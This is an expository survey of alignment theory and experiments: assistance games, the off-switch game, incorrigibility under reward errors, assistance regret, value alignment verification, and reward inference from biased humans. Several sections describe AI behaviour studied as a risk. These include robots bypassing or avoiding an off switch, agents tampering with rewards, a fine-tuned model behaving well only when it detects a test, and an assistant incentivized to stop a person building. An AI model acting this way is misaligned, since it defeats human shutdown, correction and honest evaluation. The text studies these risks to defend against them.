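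The agent can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations. If two spots on an X-ray measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm, the right treatment for one is probably safe for the other. The formal assumption is that using advice from a different situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, the first result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and randomly picks which of two actions is safe in each. Advice about one section doesn't help in the others, so the agent has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about.

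Suppose there are 30,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions, so at least 29,000 sections remain unexplored. Each wrong guess adds a risk of about one in 120,000 on average, but the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about 2%.

Better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when no mistake is fatal. The agent keeps updating a guess at the mentor's policy and normally follows it. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor is known to have chosen the proposed action. This rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be, while the learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of rounds grows, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's goes to zero,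 and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps. Over T rounds, leaving aside constants and logarithms, both the agent's loss compared with the mentor and the number of questions grow as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million rounds, this is about 3% of the rounds. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and most real situations need far more than ten.

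Unlike Kosoy's 2019 agent, this one can handle infinitely many states and doesn't need a list of possible worlds. It does need to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Kosoy's agents can outperform their advisors, while this one is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor. It never works out what the mentor wants, so if the mentor keeps ordering the worse drink, the agent will learn to order it too.

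## Proofs about games in which only the human knows the objective

A mentor or advisor answers when the agent asks, but a person can also help without being asked, for example by showing a new robot where the spare cups are because it will need them next week. Researchers study this kind of help by treating the person and the robot as two players on the same side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and most later work calls it an assistance game.

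Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. In each round they both see the state of the world and choose actions, and each sees what the other did. The aim is to find the pair of policies that earns the most reward on average. Both players earn more if the robot learns θ, so both have a reason to make that happen, even though teaching and learning aren't part of the game's definition.

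### One planner instead of two players

Games in which teammates hold different information are extremely hard to solve because each player has to reason about everything the others may have seen. General algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In an assistance game, though, the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner can therefore replace the two players.

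We can treat the game as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each round, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "point left if you want coffee and right if you want tea". The person's action then tells the coordinator something about θ. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose decision-maker can't see the whole state. Each state combines a world state with a value of θ, so 100 world states and ten possible values of θ give 1,000 combinations. The robot can therefore play its part in an optimal pair of policies using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it formed that belief.

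If the person has five actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ rules to choose from, or nearly ten million. The theorem also describes the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Without that agreement, pointing left could just as well mean tea. If the person and the robot have settled on different codes, each can follow an optimal policy and the person will get the wrong drink every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

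### Why acting naturally is a poor way to teach

Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the person's best strategy, even when the robot expects it. In their example game, the person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

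Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person acting naturally makes two staples, which are worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 in the first round, but the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

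A standard IRL robot makes the same inference, because someone who wasn't trying to teach would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The better demonstration therefore works even if the robot isn't designed to interpret the human's actions as teaching.

Teaching helps only when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so averaged over all values of θ it raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to 69.3. The implication for the data matters more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate. A robot that treats such behaviour as expert has the wrong behavioural model, and it might infer from the tour of the cupboards that the person values looking at spare cups.

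### Whether the robot leaves its off switch alone

A robot that is sure of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. Soares and co-authors tried in 2015 to remove this incentive by adjusting the robot's utility function, but at best they could make the robot indifferent to being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot that is uncertain about what the person wants can have a positive reason to keep the switch.

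The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

| Robot's choice | Person would let it continue | Person would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once and bypass the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the person will stop it whenever U is negative. U has a 25% chance of being negative, and the average loss would then be 0.25, so the person's veto saves 0.0625 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5625.

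Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than either alternative, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, operated the switch, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

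People make mistakes, of course. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, however much is at stake, then waiting is worth

0.5625 − 0.625 · p

This equals 0.5 when p is 10%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

The limit is looser for a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model with the Boltzmann formula. In this example, waiting remains the robot's best option until such a person makes the wrong decision about 20% of the time, which corresponds to a rationality parameter β of about 2.9. With β at 1, as for the café customer, waiting is worth only 0.38, so this robot would bypass the switch too.

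If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot continue, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. For a perfect judge and a belief with the same mean and spread as before, the terms are 0.158 and 0.097, so the robot gains about 0.06 by waiting.

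The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose its belief narrows to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, which still has a mean of 0.5. Waiting is then better than acting only if the person errs less than about 0.8% of the time. Once the whole range is above zero, waiting is worse than acting unless the person never errs. This makes sense if the robot's beliefs are accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

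A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then do a worse job. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", this loss in performance grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also points out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

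### When the robot's model contains an error

The theorem leaves out cases in which something has gone wrong with the robot, which are mainly what people want an off switch for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe plan, which is worth 1, and a risky plan, which is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The person recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the robot think the risky plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both values are greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky plan whatever the person tells it about θ. The error occurs when θ is 1 in 5% of all games, and these games contribute −2.5 to the average result. Since no game can be worth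 more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making it work:

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The program forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| As above, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids it | Negative |
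| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
| It gets compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| It gets compensation, and avoiding the switch pays a little | Avoids it | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from recommending the safe plan and switching the robot off if it starts on the risky one. This earns 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest. The compensation in the last two rows equals the reward the robot expected from carrying on, an approach called utility indifference. Whether this approach works depends on trivial details, such as whether the robot has another use for the parts of its switch.

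The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's belief about U is correct. A more general theorem by Milli and co-authors makes the same assumption. The faulty robot is certain that the risky plan is good, so it treats any order to stop as a human error.

A designer could fix this particular error by making the robot allow for mistakes in its own program. Suppose the faulty robot assigns a 10% probability to its reward function having the wrong sign, and knows that the person presses the switch by mistake 0.5% of the time. When the person presses it, the robot becomes about 91% sure that the risky plan is the disastrous one, and shuts down. But somebody has to anticipate each kind of error. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers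 would have to use approximations, which could also contain errors.

Milli and co-authors had suggested a more general safeguard. The robot follows orders for a fixed period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys the person from then on. This catches many errors, but Carey describes one it misses. Suppose the robot treats two different actions as the same and always performs the worse one when it acts for itself. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial period, so it passes the check. After that it will always perform the worse action, which means it will never shut down if shutting down was the better one.

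*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such a robot's treatment of a shutdown order as evidence is a feature or a bug. The argument for a feature is that a well-informed robot can do better than a fallible person's orders, as the car does with the toddler. That is a good reason for a robot with an accurate model to use its own judgement, but the person reaching for the switch usually can't tell whether the model is accurate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes a middle position. It accepts Carey's point about badly specified uncertainty, notes that too much uncertainty makes a system underperform, and suggests experiments with other ways of making systems accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed errors in the robot's model as a topic for future work.

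The 10% error rate in Carey's example is an assumption, so the example shows that the incentive can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. Still, it makes a strong case against relying on the incentive alone. Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The robot should also have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it, even if its reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

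*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and co-authors' conditions for accepting correction across a class of environments that includes tampering. By tampering, the agent can permanently replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward, and it will do so if it adds up its rewards and cares enough about the future. The paper proposes ranking several reward functions so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. Like Carey's module, this approach does not rely on uncertainty alone to make the agent obey.

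### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the theorem about the coordinator assumes the players have agreed on a plan. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms that provably let a person and an assistant learn to cooperate over repeated rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

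Their measure of success is assistance regret. For a factor α between 0 and 1, it is

α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

The best pair is the pair of fixed policies that would have earned the most over all T rounds if the players had known every preference in advance. The algorithms' average regret shrinks to zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. So if the best pair would have earned 1 in every round, the players are guaranteed to average about 0.63 per round in the long run. They may do better, but the theorem doesn't rule out a permanent loss of about 37% of the reward.

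A small example shows where this factor comes from. A customer wants one of six drinks and can ring a bell either once or twice. The robot answers each signal with a tray, and the customer is happy if the right drink is on it:

- Tray A holds coffee, tea and juice.
- Tray B holds water, milk and cocoa.
- Tray C holds coffee, tea, water and milk.

The best plan is to use A for one ring and B for two, which covers all six drinks. A planner who always adds the most useful tray starts with C, which covers four drinks. Adding A or B then covers only one more, for a total of five.

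This greedy planner can't do very badly, because with k signals, each new tray closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best plan. After k trays, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left. That is 25% for two signals and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or 37%, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method, since in their games the reward can also depend on the person's own action and the preferences arrive one at a time. But their method relies on the same diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity.

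They also prove that no efficient algorithm can do better in general. Choosing the trays is a problem called maximum coverage, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that achieving a factor above 1 − 1/e for it is NP-hard. An efficient learner with a higher factor would therefore solve problems that computer scientists believe nobody can solve quickly. It would imply that RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently. This limit matters for large games. With three signals and three possible responses, the assistant has only 27 policies, and a computer can try them all.

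### How the two players coordinate

The person's algorithm simulates a central planner that chooses policies for both players based on all the preferences so far. In each round, the person follows the planner's policy for them. The assistant, which can't see the plan, runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the person might take. It uses the reward it receives to update the algorithm for the action the person took.

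The assistant must relearn its part whenever the imagined planner changes the plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players' regret is at most the sum of the planner's regret, the regret from this relearning, and a small term for the chance that the planner changes plans unusually often. They therefore design a planner that rarely changes the plan and an assistant that adapts quickly.

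If we ignore logarithmic factors and the number of actions, total regret then grows as T^(3/4). It grows only as √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that the person can use to announce a new plan. For example, with 27 policies and three actions, the person can name any policy with a sequence of three actions. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) regret is about 3% of the maximum reward, and √T regret is about 0.1%. No algorithm can improve on √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

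The factors I left out of those percentages are large.

If each player has three actions and the unstated constants are set to 1, the first bound guarantees nothing before about 15 billion rounds, and the second guarantees nothing before about 18 million. The algorithms may learn much faster than these bounds guarantee.

### What the theorem asks of the person

These results require the person to follow the prescribed algorithm. The person must keep track of all their past preferences, work out what the imaginary planner would do, and do it even when another action would earn more that day. With the faster version, they must also send coded messages. People do not behave this way in ordinary settings such as a café. Most of the earlier theorems assume some behaviour by the person and the robot has to respond to it, whereas these theorems prescribe what both of them do.

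The assistant also sees the reward after every round, like Kosoy's Delegative RL agent but unlike an IRL agent. In a café, the robot might infer the reward from the customer's face, but it would need a reliable way to tell whether the customer is pleased or just being polite.

The person's preferences may change from round to round, but they must not depend on what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that otherwise regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose a customer wants one of three drinks and has two signals. For each signal, the robot can serve at most one drink with probability above ½, so there is always a drink that the customer will get at most half the time, whichever signal they send. If the customer wants such a drink in every round, the players earn at most ½ per round on average. The best fixed pair of policies would have earned at least ⅔ per round,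 because it can serve the two most frequently wanted drinks correctly. The regret is therefore at least ⅙ per round, or about 167 over 1,000 rounds.

That calculation compares the players with the full reward of the best pair. For three drinks, 63% of ⅔ is 0.42, so the players could still meet the weaker standard. With five drinks and four signals, the best pair earns at least 0.8 per round, and 63% of that is just over ½, so the players fail the weaker standard too. The proof uses preferences that react in the most damaging way. A customer who merely gets bored with whatever the robot has learned to serve would cause less trouble, but the theorem doesn't cover that customer either.

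### Russell on provable benefit and certification

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the papers on assistance games, the off switch and assistance regret. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out the programme behind them in three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell argues that this uncertainty is crucial to building machines of any level of intelligence that are "provably beneficial to humans".

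The proofs support the claim that deferring to people can be in the machine's interest if its prior is right and its model of human behaviour is accurate enough. The sign error in Carey's example makes the prior wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't establish whether the model is accurate.

In October 2026, The Information interviewed Russell for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell responded, "I think it's about time". InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that Russell called perfectly aligned machines that know exactly what people want unattainable. Russell also regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014,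 and rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

The headline is more pessimistic than the remark, which was about perfect alignment. It is also less of a reversal than it may seem, because a machine that knew exactly what people wanted would not need the second principle. Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. That works for a robot that can only roll around a laboratory, but becomes dangerous when a machine can act in many more ways and nobody can foresee all the consequences.

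Russell proposes mandatory government certification of AI systems before companies release them. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports the argument from an article in The Guardian. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that leading companies slow down together to allow more time for safety work. Russell objected that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft can't enter service until it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Russell saw some overlap with Amodei's plan, though, which includes independent safety evaluators inside the companies and shared standards that governments might enforce.

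To certify a system, a regulator would have to define the standard it must meet. Russell said in the October interview that it is extremely difficult to turn the wish for machines to benefit people into a precise mathematical objective, and a regulator would face the same difficulty. A narrower requirement would probably be easier to certify, such as Carey's proposal that a small, verified module can always shut the system down.

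## Tests of trained agents and experiments with people

A regulator can't certify a robot from a theorem alone, because the theorem's assumptions may be false for that robot or its user. One alternative is to test the finished robot. Another is to run experiments that check the assumptions, especially those about how people behave.

### A short exam for a robot

Brown and co-authors, in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), looked for the smallest set of questions that can certify that a robot's values agree with a person's. Suppose a café owner values an hour of serving at 0.7 and an hour of cleaning at 0.3. An examiner could ask a robot to choose between every possible pair of shifts, but two questions would make most of the others redundant. If the robot prefers one hour of serving to two of cleaning, and three hours of cleaning to one of serving, then it values an hour of serving between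 two and three times as much as an hour of cleaning.

This works because the robot's values are a weighted sum of known features. Each question compares the feature totals of two options, so each answer confines the weights to one side of a plane. A standard solver can then remove any question whose answer follows from the others. With two features, two well-chosen questions are enough for any fixed list of choices. Brown and co-authors also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can certify agreement across infinitely many environments.

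The exam is short because its assumptions exclude most ways of being wrong. For example, an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features can't be wrong about just one terrible outcome, unlike the agents that Cross and colleagues describe. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, a reproduction study, extended the method to rewards that are not weighted sums. Such rewards are common. If the owner values the first hour of cleaning much more than the tenth, questions about three hours of cleaning reveal little about ten.

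### When a robot has seen enough

A robot can also assess, while it is still learning, whether it has seen enough demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown's *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns Brown and Niekum's bound on a robot's likely loss into a rule for when to stop asking for more. The loss is divided by the difference in expected reward between the best policy and a random one, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a robot that picks correctly between two drinks 90% of the time loses 0.1 on average, while a random policy loses 0.5, so the robot scores 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The robot stops asking once it is 95% sure that its score is below a threshold the person has chosen.

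In a simulated five-by-five grid, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. In a similar set of grids, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 1,624,056 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1, and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126.

Trinh and colleagues also compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the robot's policy stops changing, and the second stops when the policy correctly predicts some demonstrations the robot has set aside. In simulated grid and driving tasks, their rule was almost always right about whether the robot was ready, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the second rule. The first rule needed even fewer but led to many more mistakes, because a policy can stop changing when several demonstrations in a row happen to show the same thing.

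Eleven people then taught a robot both tasks under each rule, without being told which rule was in use. The threshold was 0.3.

| | New rule | Policy settles | Set-aside demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

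The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The new rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated demonstrators, probably because people chose informative examples instead of random ones. People made mistakes in 14% of demonstrations on the grid and 8% in the driving task. In simulations, the rule counted the robot as ready too early less than 5% of the time, as long as no more than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

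This is good evidence that the rule tolerates ordinary mistakes. But for each task, participants either received a reward function or designed one for that environment, so the study couldn't show what happens when people care about something the robot's features leave out.

### When the robot can tell that it is being tested

The examiner of the café robot has to assume that it answers questions the way it would act. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that no finite test of behaviour can establish this if the agent can recognise when it is being tested.

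Suppose inspectors always carry a clipboard. One coffee robot always serves customers well, while another serves them well only when it sees a clipboard and otherwise pours the coffee down the sink. The two robots behave identically during inspections, so nobody can tell them apart from inspection records, however long they are.

Santos-Grueiro calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. Two hypotheses about the agent are indistinguishable under a test if they assign the same probability to every possible test record. Santos-Grueiro proves that, if evaluation-aware agents are among the possibilities, good results narrow the hypotheses only to a set that can include agents that behave well only during the test. As with the ceramic cups, behaviour in one environment (here the test) doesn't show what the agent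 will do in another (ordinary use).

The strength of the result depends on which signal the robot uses to decide when to misbehave. If the robot fails to notice the clipboard on 1% of visits and pours the coffee away each time, 100 inspections have about a 63% chance of catching it. Unannounced inspections would therefore help, but they wouldn't catch a robot that misbehaves only when it sees something no inspection includes, such as a queue out of the door.

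Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to show that such agents can exist. The model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled a test, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this behavior, but it was produced deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often training produces such a model by accident.

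Evaluators would need information besides behaviour, such as what is happening inside the agent. This is easier to get for an agent like Abbeel and Ng's, because evaluators can read its reward weights and know the program that optimises them. A large neural network trained to act directly has no explicit list of reward weights.

### What a wrong model of the person costs

An examiner can read an agent's reward weights to learn what it will pursue, but whether those weights are right depends on the model of human behaviour used to infer them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong model harms the inference. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there is nothing to check the inferred one against.

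The experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The demonstrators had biases such as optimism, an illusion of control or a short planning horizon. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better.

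An observer who has learned nothing gives each of the 64 candidates an equal probability and scores 4.16, while one who is confident in the wrong answer and gives the truth a probability of only 0.1% scores 6.91. Chan and colleagues found that observers who treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than if they had ignored the behaviour entirely. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never consider a larger one further away. The observer concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

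A biased person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. This happened for at least one setting of every bias tested except a form of loss aversion. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, merging between two cars. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to 50%.

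Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function, while an irrational person's behaviour identifies it exactly. An observer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from this, but a model with the right kind of bias and the wrong strength still often does better than the Boltzmann model.

### Learning people's biases from data

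If researchers don't know someone's biases, they could try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

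To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows what they want in some of the tasks. With known rewards, the method has two steps:

1. Train a neural network on the tasks with known rewards, so that it turns a map and a reward function into the person's behaviour, mistakes included.
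2. For a new task, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's output matches what the person does.

In the café, an observer could pay people to fetch particular drinks, learn how they go wrong, and then watch them choose for themselves.

The simulated people had biases such as overconfidence and giving in to nearby temptations. Learning these biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. An observer with an exact planner and a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Better networks could reduce this problem. The method also assumes that a person has the same biases in different tasks, which is harder to fix because people may have special shortcuts for tasks they know well.

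### How accurate the model has to be

Even a learned human model will contain errors, so it matters how strongly they affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves another negative result for the worst case, but also identifies a condition under which the error in the inferred reward stays bounded.

The negative result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how much milk to pour. Suppose an observer sees a customer pour 20 ml. Most people who dislike milk pour less, but this customer dislikes milk and is still a billion times more likely than expected to pour an amount within a trillionth of a millilitre of 20. This quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, so the observer's model is almost perfect, but the quirk explains the one action the observer saw. Hong and colleagues prove that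 for any finite record of actions, some such person exists for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. They consider this person very unlikely, because somebody would have to choose the quirk after seeing the record.

The positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. This means that its curve always bends downwards by at least some amount c. If so, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

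(2 / c) × KL

where KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction for someone with the same reward function. With unlimited data, three facts are enough to prove the bound:

1. The observer picks the parameters that make the record most likely under the assumed model.
2. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at the true parameters is lower than this peak by at least c/2 times the squared error.
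3. No model can fit the record better than the person's real choice probabilities do. The true parameters therefore fall short of the peak by at most KL.

The earlier customer has a β of 2, but the observer assumes 1 and so infers a gap of 2 between coffee and juice instead of 1, a squared error of 1. If the gap can be anything from −2 to 2, c is about 0.07 and the bound is 1.9. If the observer assumes a β of 1.8, the squared error falls to 0.012 and the bound to 0.06.

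The condition effectively fails when choices become too predictable. If the gap could be as large as 10, the curve would be almost flat at the extremes and c would be nearly zero, making the bound useless. The condition also fails if raising a reward makes an action first less likely and then more likely. Hong and colleagues show this can happen even in a simple navigation task.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.9, the divergence is at most about 400 times the error in the discount factor. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01, the observer must know the discount factor to within 0.000025.

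Hong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Skalse's negative result about discount factors, because they assume that the data identify a single set of reward parameters. This assumption rules out the potential shaping that Skalse's proof relies on.

In their experiments, more accurate models of the demonstrator led to more accurate inferred rewards. The simulated demonstrators misjudged how often they would slip in a grid, undervalued later rewards, or misjudged how strongly a lunar lander's engines would push it. Ten people also played the landing game, and the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from their play. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gave the observer models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The observer's error in locating the pad shrank as the models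 came closer to the imitation, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the observer's model improved by mixing in a copy of the behaviour it was meant to explain. Researchers who improve a model by studying psychology have no such copy, so their model's errors may not shrink as smoothly.

### An assistant that helps people build houses

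Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant with people in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person sees a translucent blueprint of a house and builds it from ten types of block, including air, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10. The assistant can build too, but it can't see the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each incorrect one. This is an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20.

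PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early block placements were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero, the new method, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search algorithm then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick an action.

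The assistant learned by playing with a simulated person, so the researchers first had to choose a model of human builders. They recorded five people in 18 sessions and compared several models with the recordings.

| Model of the builder | Typical probability given to the person's next action | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
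| Near-optimal | 1 in 900 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 in 7 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1 in 7 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The experiment in the first row directly tested Boltzmann rationality, which many of the theorems assume. People build more slowly than a Boltzmann-rational player and in ways that the model doesn't predict. Pure imitation predicts each step well, but its small errors accumulate until it falls behind. Assistants trained with the two rational models were the least helpful when paired with other simulated builders, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a model that combines imitation with planning. In simulation, the resulting assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's own block changes from 245 to 179.

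Sixteen people then took part in the main study. After a practice round, each built the same house under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an expert human. The houses were new to the AI assistants, and participants didn't know which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
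| Trained to imitate human helpers | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and a participant removed one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

### What measured help shows about a guarantee

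The study shows that an agent uncertain about a person's goal can be useful even with an imperfect model of that person. A model based on five builders was good enough to train an assistant that helped 16 participants. This result doesn't follow from any of the theorems, because they either assume that the model is correct or bound the damage in the worst case.

But the study's conditions favoured the assistant. Participants had to build a given blueprint, so their goal was definite and the researchers knew it exactly. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right. A wrong block lowered the score by one point and anybody could remove it, so there were no traps.

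The study also has too few participants to show that serious failures are rare. Even if none of 16 people experiences one, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Showing in this way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

A helpful assistant may also have the wrong incentives. In one attempt to improve PPO's results, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. The share of the house completed rose slightly, from 72.4% to 74.0%. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Counting finished blocks wouldn't necessarily reveal this incentive.

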